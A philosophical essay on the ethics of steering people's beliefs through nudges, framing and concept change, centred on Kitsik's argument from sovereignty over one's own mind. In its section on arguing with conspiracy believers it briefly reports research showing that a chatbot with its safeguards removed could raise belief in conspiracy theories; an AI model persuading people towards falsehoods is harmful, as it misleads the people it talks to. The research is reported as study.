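Prior consent can be too vague to mean much. A patient who signed an admission form agreeing that staff "may present information in helpful ways" would have consented to almost anything. But a specific request for consent can undo the intervention. To explain that "1 percent die" sounds worse than "99 percent survive", a surgeon has to tell the patient both versions before the patient can agree to hear only one.

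Approval afterwards is weak evidence that an intervention was acceptable, because the intervention can produce the approval. Patients who have come to think that an operation was right will probably be glad that somebody encouraged it, and those who died can't report any regret.

Hypothetical consent depends on the circumstances in which we imagine asking. An overconfident diagnostician would refuse a statistical model if offered one today, but might accept it after seeing a list of their own past mistakes. An engineer who can choose the imagined circumstances can usually find some in which the target would say yes.

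Representatives are most useful when nobody can ask each person separately. In *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, Kitsik discusses a proposal of this kind by Iizuka and Kobayashi (2023), who want the public to help control the system of nudges. Jurors already have something similar, since an elected legislature approved the rules that keep evidence from them. But these arrangements give people some control over the general policy and none over their own case. A patient who arrives a year after the council's vote may never have heard of it, or may have voted for the members who lost.

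Under Kitsik's demanding standard for consultation, the engineer offers the change as a way of improving the target's beliefs, explains its aim and how it is supposed to work, and leaves the target free to refuse. She states this for proposals about concepts, but it applies just as well to the hospital. Specific prior consent meets the standard, and so does a chance to opt out if the surgeon explains enough. Disclosure alone doesn't, because the patient can't refuse. A council can refuse on behalf of patients in general, but that doesn't let an individual patient refuse.

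Some interventions can't meet the standard. A judge can't ask jurors whether they mind her withholding a burglary conviction, because they would then know about it. She can only tell them in general terms that the rules keep some evidence from them, and why.

### Knowing about a nudge and being able to resist it

Telling people that nudges are used in general is easy to confuse with telling them about a specific nudge. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) lists three facts that someone might disclose about a cafeteria: the healthy food is at eye level, its position affects what people choose, and somebody put it there for that reason. Each fact has a general version about cafeterias or nudges as a whole. Hausman and Welch want governments to inform people of efforts to exploit their "decision-making foibles", which a general announcement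 might achieve. The philosopher Luc Bovens asks for more. He wants a watchful person to be able to recognise each particular nudge.

People also use "transparent" for four different things:

1. The nudger would be able or willing to defend the nudge in public.
2. The nudger actually tells people about it.
3. The people it affects could easily find out about it.
4. They actually know about it.

A hospital that described its policy in a newspaper would have told the public, but most of its patients might still know nothing about it.

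Many writers argue that nudges should be transparent because a nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it, and people can easily resist only what they can easily become aware of. De Marco and Douglas reject this last claim. In their example, the head of a company has its cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. Liliana is tempted by the chocolate pudding, but reminds herself of her diet and leaves it. Neither knows that the position of the food affects what people choose, but both easily resist the nudge.

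One might object that Liliana has resisted the pudding but not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to act against it. De Marco and Douglas think resistance in this sense has little moral importance. A nudge might have only a tiny effect on someone, who easily chooses according to her own values anyway. On the objector's definition, she still can't easily resist it, simply because she doesn't know about it. It would be strange to condemn the nudge for that reason.

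The same is true of beliefs. A statistician who habitually turns survival rates into death rates can resist the hospital's wording without suspecting that anyone chose it. And people can't always resist an influence they know about. Participants in the experiments with "see" understood that the word can mean "know", but its usual associations still affected their judgments.

Disclosure may even make a nudge harder to resist. Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them it did so to increase their savings. De Marco and Douglas point out that employees may take this as a credible recommendation and so be less likely to opt out. But they would then be staying in the scheme partly because they had been given a reason to, so it isn't clear that they have lost any control.

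### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, a hospital that tells patients about its wording will lose much of the benefit. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving some participants a nudge and others the same nudge with a message explaining it.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments on disclosing nudges and finds that disclosure rarely made them less effective. The clearest exception was a default that donated part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. When the researchers disclosed the default, the share of participants who donated fell from 62 to 50 percent.

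*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Nudges affected what people did slightly more when researchers disclosed them, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). But this result is fragile. Two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, moved the estimate just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared among studies that included a group with no nudge. So there is little evidence that disclosure weakens these nudges, and no good reason to think it strengthens them.

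Many participants didn't take in the disclosure, which is one reason for caution. Michaelsen notes that in several studies only about half of them or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In two studies of a preselected option, about a third of participants noticed the preselection unaided, and almost 60 percent did when a message pointed it out. The message therefore informed only about a quarter of the people who read it.

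The messages could also put pressure on people. Many experiments nudged participants to answer extra survey questions without pay, and one message told them that by doing so "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Participants recruited online often depend on the researchers' approval to get paid, and may have agreed for that reason.

Experiments that test whether disclosure weakens a nudge also need to establish first that the nudge works. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, though some nudges may still work well.

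Defaults accounted for 88 percent of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and only two of the studies in their main analysis of behaviour took place in ordinary settings. The hospital's wording is more like the nudges that change how people receive information than like defaults. There were only nine results on how disclosing such nudges affected behaviour, and their average of −0.06 was indistinguishable from zero. These results are also about behaviour, so we still don't know whether patients who learn why the surgeon said "survive" end up with the same beliefs about the operation as patients who don't.

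The timing of disclosure seems to affect trust. Michaelsen found that telling people about a nudge in advance generally didn't lower their opinion of whoever was responsible, but in two experiments, finding out afterwards did. So a hospital that hopes for approval after the operation takes a bigger risk than one that explains itself beforehand.

### Which nudges people accept

Surveys are the best available evidence of what people would agree to if asked. In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017) surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of eight countries on whether they approved of 15 policies, such as calorie labels and automatic enrolment with a green energy supplier. Strong majorities approved in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Chinese and South Korean respondents approved of nearly all the policies. Approval was much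 lower in Japan, as it had been in earlier surveys in Denmark and Hungary.

People seem to care more about what a nudge leads to than about how it works. In American figures from Research Live's *BE bites*, 80 percent approved of enrolling people in retirement savings plans automatically, but 73 percent disapproved of automatically giving $50 of their tax return to the Red Cross. Both policies are defaults that people can opt out of.

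The 15 policies included subliminal advertisements in cinemas against smoking and overeating. Sunstein and colleagues don't count these as nudges, because people aren't consciously aware of them. They expected people to reject the advertisements. Earlier surveys in the United States and Europe had found such objections, but the new survey didn't find them in every country. Hausman and Welch thought that subliminal messages could threaten liberty more than an open legal penalty, so this result should worry anyone who thinks a majority's approval is enough to justify a policy.

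Acceptance also depends on whether people think a policy works. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* (2024) calls this the most consistent finding in the field, identified in 11 of the 28 studies in its overview. So some people who approve of a nudge might change their minds if they learned it had almost no effect.

Surveys generally find that people prefer open interventions to hidden ones. For example, Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers found more support for telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan than for enrolling them in it by default. As Michaelsen points out, these are different policies, so people may simply prefer information to defaults. A better test would compare the same default with and without an explanation.

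Most of these questions concern food, money or energy, and someone who is happy for the government to move sweets away from the till might not want it to manage their opinion of a vaccine. Also, even if a survey finds that 80 percent of patients approve of the hospital's policy, the surgeon doesn't know whether the next patient is one of the other 20 percent.

### Teaching people skills

The hospital could help patients become harder to steer, instead of asking their permission to steer them. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with boosts in 2017. A boost teaches people a skill that they can use or ignore. It needs their cooperation, and it should keep working after the teaching ends, whereas a default stops working when someone removes it.

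A good example is a method for understanding medical tests. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease. A test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result to 10 percent of healthy people. If you test positive, how likely are you to have the disease? Many people's answers are far too high. It's easier to imagine 1,000 people:

- 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive.
- 990 don't have it, and 99 of them test positive.

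Only 9 of the 108 people with positive results, about 8 percent, have the disease. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reported that a computer tutorial could teach people to work with counts like these in under two hours. Those people retained the method better than people who had learned to put the probabilities into a formula.

A patient who has learned to turn survival rates into numbers of deaths can similarly check the surgeon's wording. The skill doesn't favour accepting or refusing the operation. But the choice of which skills to teach can favour one side. A court that warned jurors about criminal records but never about overconfident eyewitnesses would correct only mistakes that hurt defendants with records.

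People can also nudge themselves. Samuli Reijula and Hertwig call this self-nudging and suggest teaching people how nudges work so that they can redesign their own surroundings. The hospital manager who worries too much about the canteen could ask her assistant to put patient safety first in every report. This would direct her attention just as the assistant's secret rearrangement did, but she would have chosen it. She would first have to recognise the problem, though. Ahlstrom-Vij argued for not consulting people on the grounds that those who most need help tend not to see that they need it. Such people are also unlikely to nudge themselves.

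A court or employer can require training against bias, so it doesn't rely on people to diagnose themselves. Kitsik suggests teaching jurors about their biases and how to counteract them. There is some evidence that such training can work. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had adults play a computer game or watch a video that explained common biases. The games reduced bias by roughly a third immediately afterwards and by about a quarter at least two months later. The videos reduced it by slightly under a fifth both times.

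Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a realistic decision. In their 2019 study, 290 business students worked on a case that tempted them to look only for evidence supporting their first idea. Students who had already done the training were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed that idea. They didn't know the case was connected to the training. But most of the bias remained in the first study, and neither study tested jurors or criminal records. Kitsik concedes that education would take longer and cost more than withholding evidence, and might leave jurors less reliable.

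Besides accuracy on one question, it matters whether people get better at forming beliefs. Daniella Meehan imagines Harry, whose flatmate offers him a discount on a reliable newspaper and leaves neutral news programmes on the television. Harry's beliefs may improve, but Meehan compares this to putting bubble wrap around a vase, which stays as fragile as before. Robin McKenna replies that better sources might improve Harry's habits too. They might, but a course in judging sources aims directly at improving those habits, and Harry could still use what he learned after moving out.

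### Public debate before an election

A government worried about low turnout has a similar choice. Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, contrasts a programme of nudges with setting aside three days before the election for public discussion and debate. The debates are meant to raise political engagement, so that more people have their own reasons to vote. Kitsik uses the contrast to show that a less controlling method may be available even if it is harder to carry out. When such a method is available, people can more reasonably object to being steered.

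Riley accepts that particular nudges can be permissible and can respect autonomy, but objects to a whole programme of them. Together, the nudges could leave people with fewer chances to practise thinking critically, including about their own goals. Riley regards this as a form of epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs people as thinkers. Three days of debate would give people some practice in thinking critically.

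But the debates would cost a great deal and might not reach nonvoters. Someone who can't be bothered to spend half an hour voting probably won't spend three days discussing the election, and someone who works shifts or looks after small children may be unable to. A reminder on the morning of the election would reach more of them. The two methods also have different aims, since a reminder is meant to get more people to vote, whereas some people might sensibly conclude after three days of debate that no candidate deserves their vote.

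### Arguing with people who seem unlikely to listen

People often defend steering by saying that argument is useless against entrenched beliefs. Conspiracy theories are a hard case, because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether arguments against these theories fail because they are too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's.

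"Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" reports experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Participants then had a three-round written conversation with an AI chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Conversations about unrelated topics had no comparable effect. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

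A fall of 20 percent would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants still leaned towards the theory. They had also agreed to a conversation in a paid study, and many other believers might avoid such a conversation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence can't change such people's beliefs.

Later experiments suggest that the arguments caused most of the effect. In 2025 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect disappeared when they told the chatbot to persuade people without using facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

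Explicit argument can also mislead. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that a chatbot with its safeguards removed could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as lower it. Like a frame or a trusted messenger, an argument improves people's beliefs only if the person or system using it is right. But an argument at least states claims that people can look up and dispute, which they can't do with a flattering photograph.

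### Deliberating about a shared language

In both argument and training, one person tries to improve another. Kitsik also describes a way for people to improve their own beliefs together, which she calls participatory conceptual engineering. People openly discuss how to change the language around them, mainly to govern their own thinking. The language they hear shapes their concepts, and they can't revise them just by deciding to, so helping to change the shared language gives them some indirect control.

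Kitsik borrows an example from Georgi Gardiner about affection for someone in authority. A person who calls the feeling "true love" may think it worth great sacrifices to pursue. If they call it "limerence", an obsessive infatuation, they may see it as a problem to overcome, and if they call it "puppy love", they may expect it to pass. Which word comes to mind depends partly on how other people talk. By joining a discussion about what these words should mean, people help decide how they and others will understand such feelings.

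Participation can be fairly modest. When friends in a pub say that sexual harassment can only be something a boss does to an employee, one of them can ask why the term should exclude harassment in the street. The others can answer back and may change the questioner's mind, unlike in the strategies of Pinder and Nimtz, where influential people adopt a new usage and everyone else picks it up.

One objection is that some people know more about a concept than others. People with disabilities, or researchers who study disability, might seem best placed to decide how everyone should use the word "disability". Kitsik replies that other speakers also know something relevant, such as whether a new term confuses them or whether they avoid the subject for fear of giving offence. She accepts that wide participation may sometimes make a discussion worse, but thinks letting people govern their own beliefs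 can be worth it. This won't persuade those who care only about true belief. Kitsik doesn't recommend the method for quantum physics, and she doubts it suits beliefs about climate change. It works better for social stereotypes and everyday ideas about good and bad behaviour.

Scale is a harder problem, since one person in a pub has almost no effect on a language with millions of speakers. Kitsik says people need only make reasonable efforts, and can have some control without having sole control. She also thinks that for the method to work, schools must teach people how to disagree respectfully and public debate must become more equal, but she offers only general advice on how to achieve this.

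Even then, most speakers would miss most of the discussions. If the participants agree to drop a word and the new usage spreads, people who weren't there will pick it up from others, just as they would if a few trendsetters had chosen it. It is an improvement that these people could have joined the discussion, but nobody will have offered them the change, explained it or given them a real chance to refuse.

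## The argument from sovereignty over one's own mind

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation, recovers well, and then learns why the doctor said "99 percent survive". The figure was correct and the operation was the right choice. Kitsik thinks the patient could still reasonably complain, because people are entitled to govern how they form their own beliefs. Her argument has roughly four premises:

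1. **Domain.** Reasonably competent adults have a domain of belief formation that is theirs to govern, and others may not treat it in certain ways without their consent.
2. **Reasonable complaint.** Suppose an engineer exercises significant control over this domain without consulting the target, and could in principle have persuaded, informed or educated the target openly. The target could then reasonably regard the engineering as a violation of their sovereignty.
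3. **Actual cases.** Some engineering that aims at people's epistemic good fits this description.
4. **Moral weight.** If a target could reasonably regard an act as a violation of their sovereignty, that is a pro tanto reason against it.

It follows that there is a pro tanto reason against such engineering, even when it works well.

The patient's case seems to fit. The doctor chose the wording for its effect without consulting the patient, and an open recommendation would have taken perhaps a minute.

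This complaint depends on the doctor's intention. A doctor who says "99 percent survive" out of habit has the same effect on the patient but isn't doing cognitive engineering. The argument doesn't apply to that doctor, even though the patient can't tell the difference, because sovereignty concerns who governs. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whom Kitsik draws on in a later paper, says that autonomy is violated from the outside when another person imposes their will. Someone who stumbles into you on a bus may move you as far as someone who shoves you towards the door, but only the one who shoves you has tried to decide where you go.

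Kitsik defines paternalistic cognitive engineering as engineering that the target could reasonably regard as a violation. If reasonable complaints of violation have moral weight, then by definition there is a reason against everything in the category. To show that any real practice belongs in the category, she also needs the claim that people can reasonably complain when an engineer steers them instead of using an open method. She acknowledges assuming this "without much argument".

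### Mill and Feinberg on sovereignty

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". In 1983 the philosopher Joel Feinberg compared this to a state's sovereignty over its territory. If I am sovereign over my body, then "I, and I alone, decide" what happens to it, as long as I am capable of deciding. For example, a surgeon repairing a patient's hernia may not also take out a healthy appendix without asking, to save the patient trouble later. This would violate the patient's sovereignty even if the appendix would have become infected the following year.

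Kitsik applies the same idea to belief formation and distinguishes the resulting complaint from the worry that engineers make mistakes. Mill's main concern about paternalism was that paternalists are fallible, so an opinion they silence may be true. Conceptual engineers can be wrong about whether an idea is false and about what a new word will bring to mind. The philosopher Teresa Marques worries that well-meaning engineers could cause "meaning perversions", like the shifts in the meaning of "heroic" and "enemy of the people" under oppressive regimes. Another worry is that a government ministry that managed the public's concepts could abuse them to manufacture consent to its policies.

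Unlike the two earlier worries, the complaint about sovereignty would apply even to an engineer who was always right and always honest. Feinberg thought people usually achieve their own good better by making their own decisions. He held that even when people don't, others may not intervene, because autonomy "is even more important a thing than personal well-being". Kitsik's conclusion is weaker. She claims only that a violation of sovereignty counts against an act, so she can accept that a large enough benefit sometimes justifies the violation.

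### Whether belief is a domain like the body

Other people can mostly leave your body alone, but not your beliefs. Anyone who talks within earshot may change what you think, and nobody asks permission first. You also need this influence, since you learn most of what you know from others.

In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) argues that this dependence makes autonomy a misleading name for good thinking. He imagines a planet where philosophers praise the virtue of "shouting down". When pressed, they explain that it means choosing the right people and the right time to refuse to listen, and that one should usually listen respectfully. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name, because the virtue it refers to is mostly relying on other people well. He thinks the name also makes it harder to criticise conspiracy theorists who tell everyone to "do your own research".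 He prefers "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly.

Kitsik can answer this because by epistemic autonomy she means self-governance, not self-reliance. People govern themselves in this sense when they have the motivation and ability to exercise rational control over their beliefs. They can do so by taking a logic class, arguing with friends, or deciding that a doctor knows best. She accepts that the word "autonomy" may mislead people but keeps it.

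Levy also says that autonomy in debates about informed consent or politics may be entirely different from the virtue he is criticising. The patient's complaint is about consent, so Levy's argument doesn't directly count against it.

His account of good dependence may even support the patient. On that account, people who rely on others well consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim is plausible. A patient can do this much more easily with an open recommendation than with an unnoticed choice of wording.

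A different objection is that people don't decide what to believe. If you see rain outside, you can't choose to believe that it's dry. The philosopher Catherine Elgin distinguishes belief, which she describes as involuntarily feeling that something is so, from acceptance, which is endorsing a claim on reflection. Kitsik reports that Elgin thinks we can govern only what we accept. Levy goes further and says it is not far from the truth that "beliefs happen to people". In his view, we only direct our attention and gather evidence, and our existing beliefs cause us to do even that.

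People could have sovereignty over their beliefs without directly deciding what they believe, just as they have sovereignty over their bodies without deciding how fast their hearts beat. A doctor still needs consent before giving them a drug that slows the heart. Sovereignty gives people a say in what others do to their bodies, and they could have the same say in what others do to their minds. Kitsik's participatory conceptual engineering would even give people some indirect control over their unreflective associations.

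It is also hard to deny that some ways of changing beliefs require consent. Suppose a government used subliminal messages in cinemas, like those that worried Hausman and Welch, to make people believe true claims about vaccines. The audience would end up with true beliefs and no physical injury, but many would feel that the government had no right to do this to them. So there seems to be some domain of the mind over which a person is sovereign. The comparison with the body doesn't show where its limits are, because we can avoid touching someone's body, but there is no equivalent for the mind.

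The limits may also depend on what the belief is about. Mill was writing about the part of life that concerns only the person living it, but a juror's belief about a defendant's guilt may send someone else to prison. Kitsik suggests that self-governance matters especially for beliefs about how people should live and for social stereotypes, and less for beliefs about climate change, but says she doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that experts can settle much of the climate question for everyone but can't settle for you what counts as true love. Experts can also settle whether a vaccine is safe, though, and that wouldn't make it acceptable to flash the vaccine messages. Perhaps people have less reason to insist on working out some questions for themselves, but can still object to certain ways of making them believe the answer.

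### How much control is significant

Kitsik doesn't say how much control is significant. An obvious measure is how much an intervention changes what people think. In the lung cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues, the wording must have made a difference for at least 26 people in 100, which is a lot for a small change in a table. Accuracy prompts on Facebook, by contrast, barely reduced the sharing of misinformation. By this measure, people have a much stronger complaint about the wording than about the prompts.

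But the size of the effect can't be the whole answer, because open arguments can have large effects too, as in the AI conversations about conspiracy theories. A conclusive argument can change your mind completely and still leave you to decide what to believe.

Kitsik says that open methods leave people with more control over their beliefs. This suggests that a better measure is how far the result depends on the engineer's choice instead of the target's own assessment. Someone making a good argument chooses what to say, but its success depends on the listener finding it convincing after thinking about it. The doctor who frames a figure one way relies on patients not thinking about the other way of putting it.

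On this measure, the same method can control some people and not others, and an attempt to control someone can fail. Suppose the doctor chooses the favourable wording for a statistician, who sees through it and refuses the operation. The doctor hasn't controlled the statistician's belief, so Kitsik's premise about significant control doesn't apply. Yet the statistician might be annoyed, with some justification. We can explain this without changing the argument by saying that attempting a violation is also objectionable, just as it is objectionable to try to read someone's diary even if it turns out to be locked.

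Many small influences are a harder case. A single picture or default may have a trivial effect, but one institution may be responsible for hundreds of them. If a city's health department chose the words of every leaflet, poster and school lesson for their effect on residents, the residents could reasonably object to the programme without objecting much to any one poster. A plausible threshold would therefore have to account for how often the same engineer acts on the same people, and how much the subject matters to them. This makes the claim about significant control rather vague. The doctor, who influenced a decision about surgery, fairly clearly crosses the threshold and a single reminder about accuracy probably does not, but the many cases in between will remain disputed.

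Levy's view of belief suggests that arranging people's surroundings could give someone considerable control over what they believe. He thinks people mostly respond rationally to what the sources they trust seem to believe. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an ordinary person in a racist society may be rational to hold racist beliefs, if the recognised authorities teach them. People in that position depend heavily on whoever arranges the cues around them. This is a reason to care about the quality of the cues, but it also makes arranging them a greater exercise of control. Levy concedes that he neglected who should design nudges and that more consultation would help, mainly by improving trust and stopping designers from ignoring marginalised groups' interests.

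### Whether an open method was available

For Kitsik, an open method can be available even if it is harder, slower, more expensive and "not quite as effective". She thinks teaching jurors about their biases, despite its drawbacks, is available enough for them to regard withholding past convictions from them as a violation.

One might object that it isn't reasonable to expect everyone to use the best method whatever its drawbacks. A patient couldn't reasonably demand that the surgeon teach them a month of statistics before mentioning a risk. Kitsik can accept this example, since a less demanding open method is available, such as giving both figures. She can also separate whether an act violates someone's sovereignty from whether it is wrong. Jurors may be reasonable in thinking that the court violated their sovereignty but, given how much is at stake for the defendant, unreasonable in thinking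 that it was wrong to do so. On this approach, the drawbacks of an open method usually affect whether a violation is justified, and only rarely whether there is a violation at all.

The phrase "not quite as effective" doesn't cover cases where an open method would hardly work. The overconfident clinicians in Ahlstrom-Vij's argument are one such case, since they would listen to the case for using a statistical model and then decline to use it. It is unclear whether open persuasion counts as available when everyone knows it will fail.

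This seems to depend on why persuasion would fail. If the clinicians would understand the case for the model and reject it, the health department is requiring the model because it knows their answer and doesn't accept it. They may be wrong about the model, but their complaint is stronger because the department is overriding a decision they would actually make. Now suppose a patient is so frightened by the word "die" that they can't take in anything the doctor says afterwards. Mentioning survival first, and giving the mortality figure once the patient is calmer, may help the patient weigh the evidence. McKenna has suggested presenting information in ways that help people take in the evidence properly, and Kitsik agrees that this can support self-governance.

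Kitsik argues that conceptual engineers have an open method available. Suppose someone wants to spread revised gender terms so that people notice inequality more often. To justify the campaign, this person must be able to explain why inequality deserves that attention. They could then give the same explanation to the people whose attention they want to change. They could also invite people to try out the revised terms, which would still be an open method.

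One weakness of the argument is that explaining something to anyone who asks is much easier than explaining it to everyone who speaks a language. Each speaker can object that the campaigner could have told them, even though telling every speaker was impossible. Publishing the reasons where people can easily find them would help, though most people would never look.

The other weak point is that the open method may not achieve the same thing. Lessons about inequality might convince people that it is common without making it come to mind whenever they hear the word "woman". Kitsik acknowledges the difference but says both methods serve the general aim of getting people to pay attention to inequality. An engineer could reply that the aim is narrower, to make inequality come to mind automatically, and that only changing the concept would achieve it. But if describing the aim narrowly were enough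 to avoid the complaint, the excuse would be too easy. The doctor, for instance, could say that the aim was to get the patient to agree without feeling anxious, and that no open method would achieve this. So the relevant aim should probably be the benefit the engineer would cite to justify the intervention, such as a good decision about the operation.

The target may have a complaint even if there is no open alternative. Kitsik says it is reasonable to object to significant control "especially" when an open method exists, which leaves room for objecting when none does. The cinema audience wouldn't feel much better about the hidden messages if the government explained that nothing else had worked.

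### Why a possible complaint counts

Suppose a hospital uses the favourable wording with 100 patients. If they knew, 20 would feel that it had violated their sovereignty and 80 wouldn't mind. Both attitudes may be reasonable, because some people want to make important decisions themselves and others are glad when a competent person spares them the trouble. Kitsik accepts this, so she needs to explain why the 20 patients' possible complaint counts against the wording when the 80 might appreciate it.

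She compares the problem to hugging. Perhaps most people like spontaneous hugs and find it annoying when someone asks first, while others reasonably regard an unrequested hug as a violation. She suggests that if you don't know how someone feels about this, you should perhaps not hug them, or should ask, because sovereignty is mainly a right not to be treated in certain ways without consent, not a right to be treated as one prefers. Someone who would have liked a hug and doesn't get one has missed something pleasant, but nobody has violated their sovereignty.

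Kitsik leaves the differences between hugs and concepts for others to discuss. One important difference is that you can ask each person and hug only those who say yes, whereas a campaign to change how a whole country talks can't leave out those who object. Respecting their wishes would deny the benefit to everyone, including the people who wanted it. This problem doesn't arise in the hospital, where the surgeon can ask each patient or give everyone an open recommendation.

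Kitsik also needs to explain what the 20 patients are right about. She deliberately avoids saying that the wording objectively violates anyone's sovereignty, because she doubts there is a clear line between intrusive and harmless practices. But if the wording doesn't violate anyone's sovereignty, the 20 patients are mistaken when they say it violated theirs. It isn't obvious why even a reasonable mistake should count against the doctor.

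The hugging comparison suggests a solution, although Kitsik doesn't put it this way, which is that people may be able to set part of the boundary themselves. An unrequested hug violates the bodily sovereignty of someone who objects to such hugs, but not of someone who welcomes them. In the same way, the wording would violate the sovereignty of the 20 patients but not of the other 80, and each group would be right about its own case. The boundary would still have to be reasonable, so a man who feels invaded whenever someone politely disagrees with him couldn't make ordinary argument a violation of his sovereignty.

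On this reading, a doctor who doesn't ask risks violating the patient's sovereignty. Similarly, if you take a neighbour's bicycle without asking, the neighbour may turn out not to mind, but you still had a reason not to take it, because you didn't know that. This makes the claim about moral weight plausible. It also means that the strength of the reason depends on how large the risk is. If only one patient in 10,000 would object to some wording, the reason against using it is weak. Surveys of what people accept would then be relevant, though they could never remove the reason entirely.

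Kitsik's test is narrower than the one Castro and colleagues use to decide whether a platform change is permissible, because Kitsik asks only whether someone could reasonably see a violation. A Facebook user might therefore have a genuine complaint about Click-Gap even if Castro and colleagues are right that the company was justified in using it.

### True beliefs and rational beliefs

Some philosophers defend steering what people believe by pointing to the quality of the resulting beliefs. In a 2023 defence of nudges on belief, Kengo Miyazono considers a health department that announces a vaccine in favourable terms, for example by saying how many people have no severe side effects. Miyazono prefers this to hiding information about rare side effects, because people can still look up whatever they like.

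Miyazono thinks the main problem is that beliefs formed under the influence of a frame are often irrational. The wording has no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe. The proposed solution is that a nudge on belief is justifiable if it meets two conditions:

- The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- The person is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

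A nudge may meet the second condition even if responding to frames is irrational. Information about side effects has to be worded somehow, and if the department doesn't choose a favourable wording, people may respond just as irrationally to another. In that case, the nudge replaces one irrational influence with another and makes people's beliefs more accurate.

Some useful nudges fail the second condition. Suppose people overestimate how many accidents vaccines have caused. An official could mention an arbitrary low number first, because people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard. This might make their estimates more accurate. But if people would otherwise have heard no such number, the official has added an avoidable irrational influence, so the nudge fails.

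These conditions are a sensible answer to the worry about irrationality, but not to the complaint about sovereignty. They compare the beliefs people would have with and without a nudge, whether or not anyone intended the influence. Miyazono accepts that intention is irrelevant here, since a frame can distort people's judgments even if nobody chose it for that purpose. But intention matters a great deal for sovereignty. A patient has to hear about a risk in some words, but nobody has to choose those words to steer the patient.

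The doctor's wording might well meet both conditions, because it made the patient more likely to reach the right answer and, if the only alternative was hearing "1 percent die", no more likely to be irrational. The patient would still have the same complaint. So Miyazono's conditions can't be enough to show that a nudge is justified overall, unless people have no right to govern their own beliefs or something else outweighs that right. Keeping information accessible reduces the engineer's control, because a suspicious patient can look up the risk of dying, but this helps only patients who think to look.

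According to Kitsik, McKenna doubts that we have any reason to think intellectual autonomy is more important than true beliefs or knowledge about things that matter to us. This is a good point against anyone who thinks autonomy always comes first, as Feinberg seems to. But a right needn't protect the most valuable thing available. If your neighbour secretly replants your garden while you are away, you can object that the decision was yours to make, even if the new garden is much nicer and you care more about flowers than about gardening.

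The value of autonomy does affect how strong the right is. If governing one's own beliefs mattered very little, a modest gain in accuracy would outweigh a violation of the right. Kitsik doesn't say here how much it matters. Someone who cares only about true belief will also deny that patients lose anything when a doctor steers them to the truth, and the argument gives that person little reason to reconsider. It will persuade mainly those who already feel that the patient's complaint makes sense.

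### A right, an ideal and a duty

In her later paper, Kitsik separates three things people may mean when they say an intervention threatens autonomy. The argument from sovereignty relies on only one of these, autonomy as a right not to have others exercise excessive control over one's beliefs. This right doesn't entitle anyone to surroundings that have no influence on them, which would be impossible.

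Autonomy can also be an ideal, in that a person's life goes better if they want to govern their beliefs well and are able to. Governing them well includes questioning the ideas built into one's language, which Nietzsche described as inherited from our "most foolish as well as most intelligent ancestors". Finally, people may have a duty to their community to look after their own beliefs. Kitsik traces this idea to the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that the duty applies to everyone, not just leaders and thinkers.

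Meehan's example of Harry shows how the ideal, the duty and the right differ. Harry's flatmate steers him towards better news with a newspaper discount and neutral television programmes. Kitsik reads Meehan's worry about Harry as concerning either the ideal or the duty, but we can also ask whether the flatmate has violated Harry's right.

| Autonomy as | The complaint | Who has reason to complain | What would answer it |
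|---|---|---|---|
| A right | The flatmate is managing Harry's beliefs without asking him | Harry | Asking Harry and accepting his answer |
| An ideal | Harry isn't learning to choose and judge sources, so he misses part of a good life | Harry, and people who care about him | Helping Harry to develop the interest and skill |
| A duty | The flatmate is doing work that Harry owes it to others to do | People who rely on Harry to be a responsible citizen | Harry taking more care over what he believes |

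The complaint about Harry's right is probably the weakest of the three. He can refuse the discount and change the channel, and his flatmate, who also lives there, is entitled to watch the news. The complaint would be stronger if the flatmate had secretly blocked Harry's usual websites, or had studied his habits to work out when he was least likely to change the channel.

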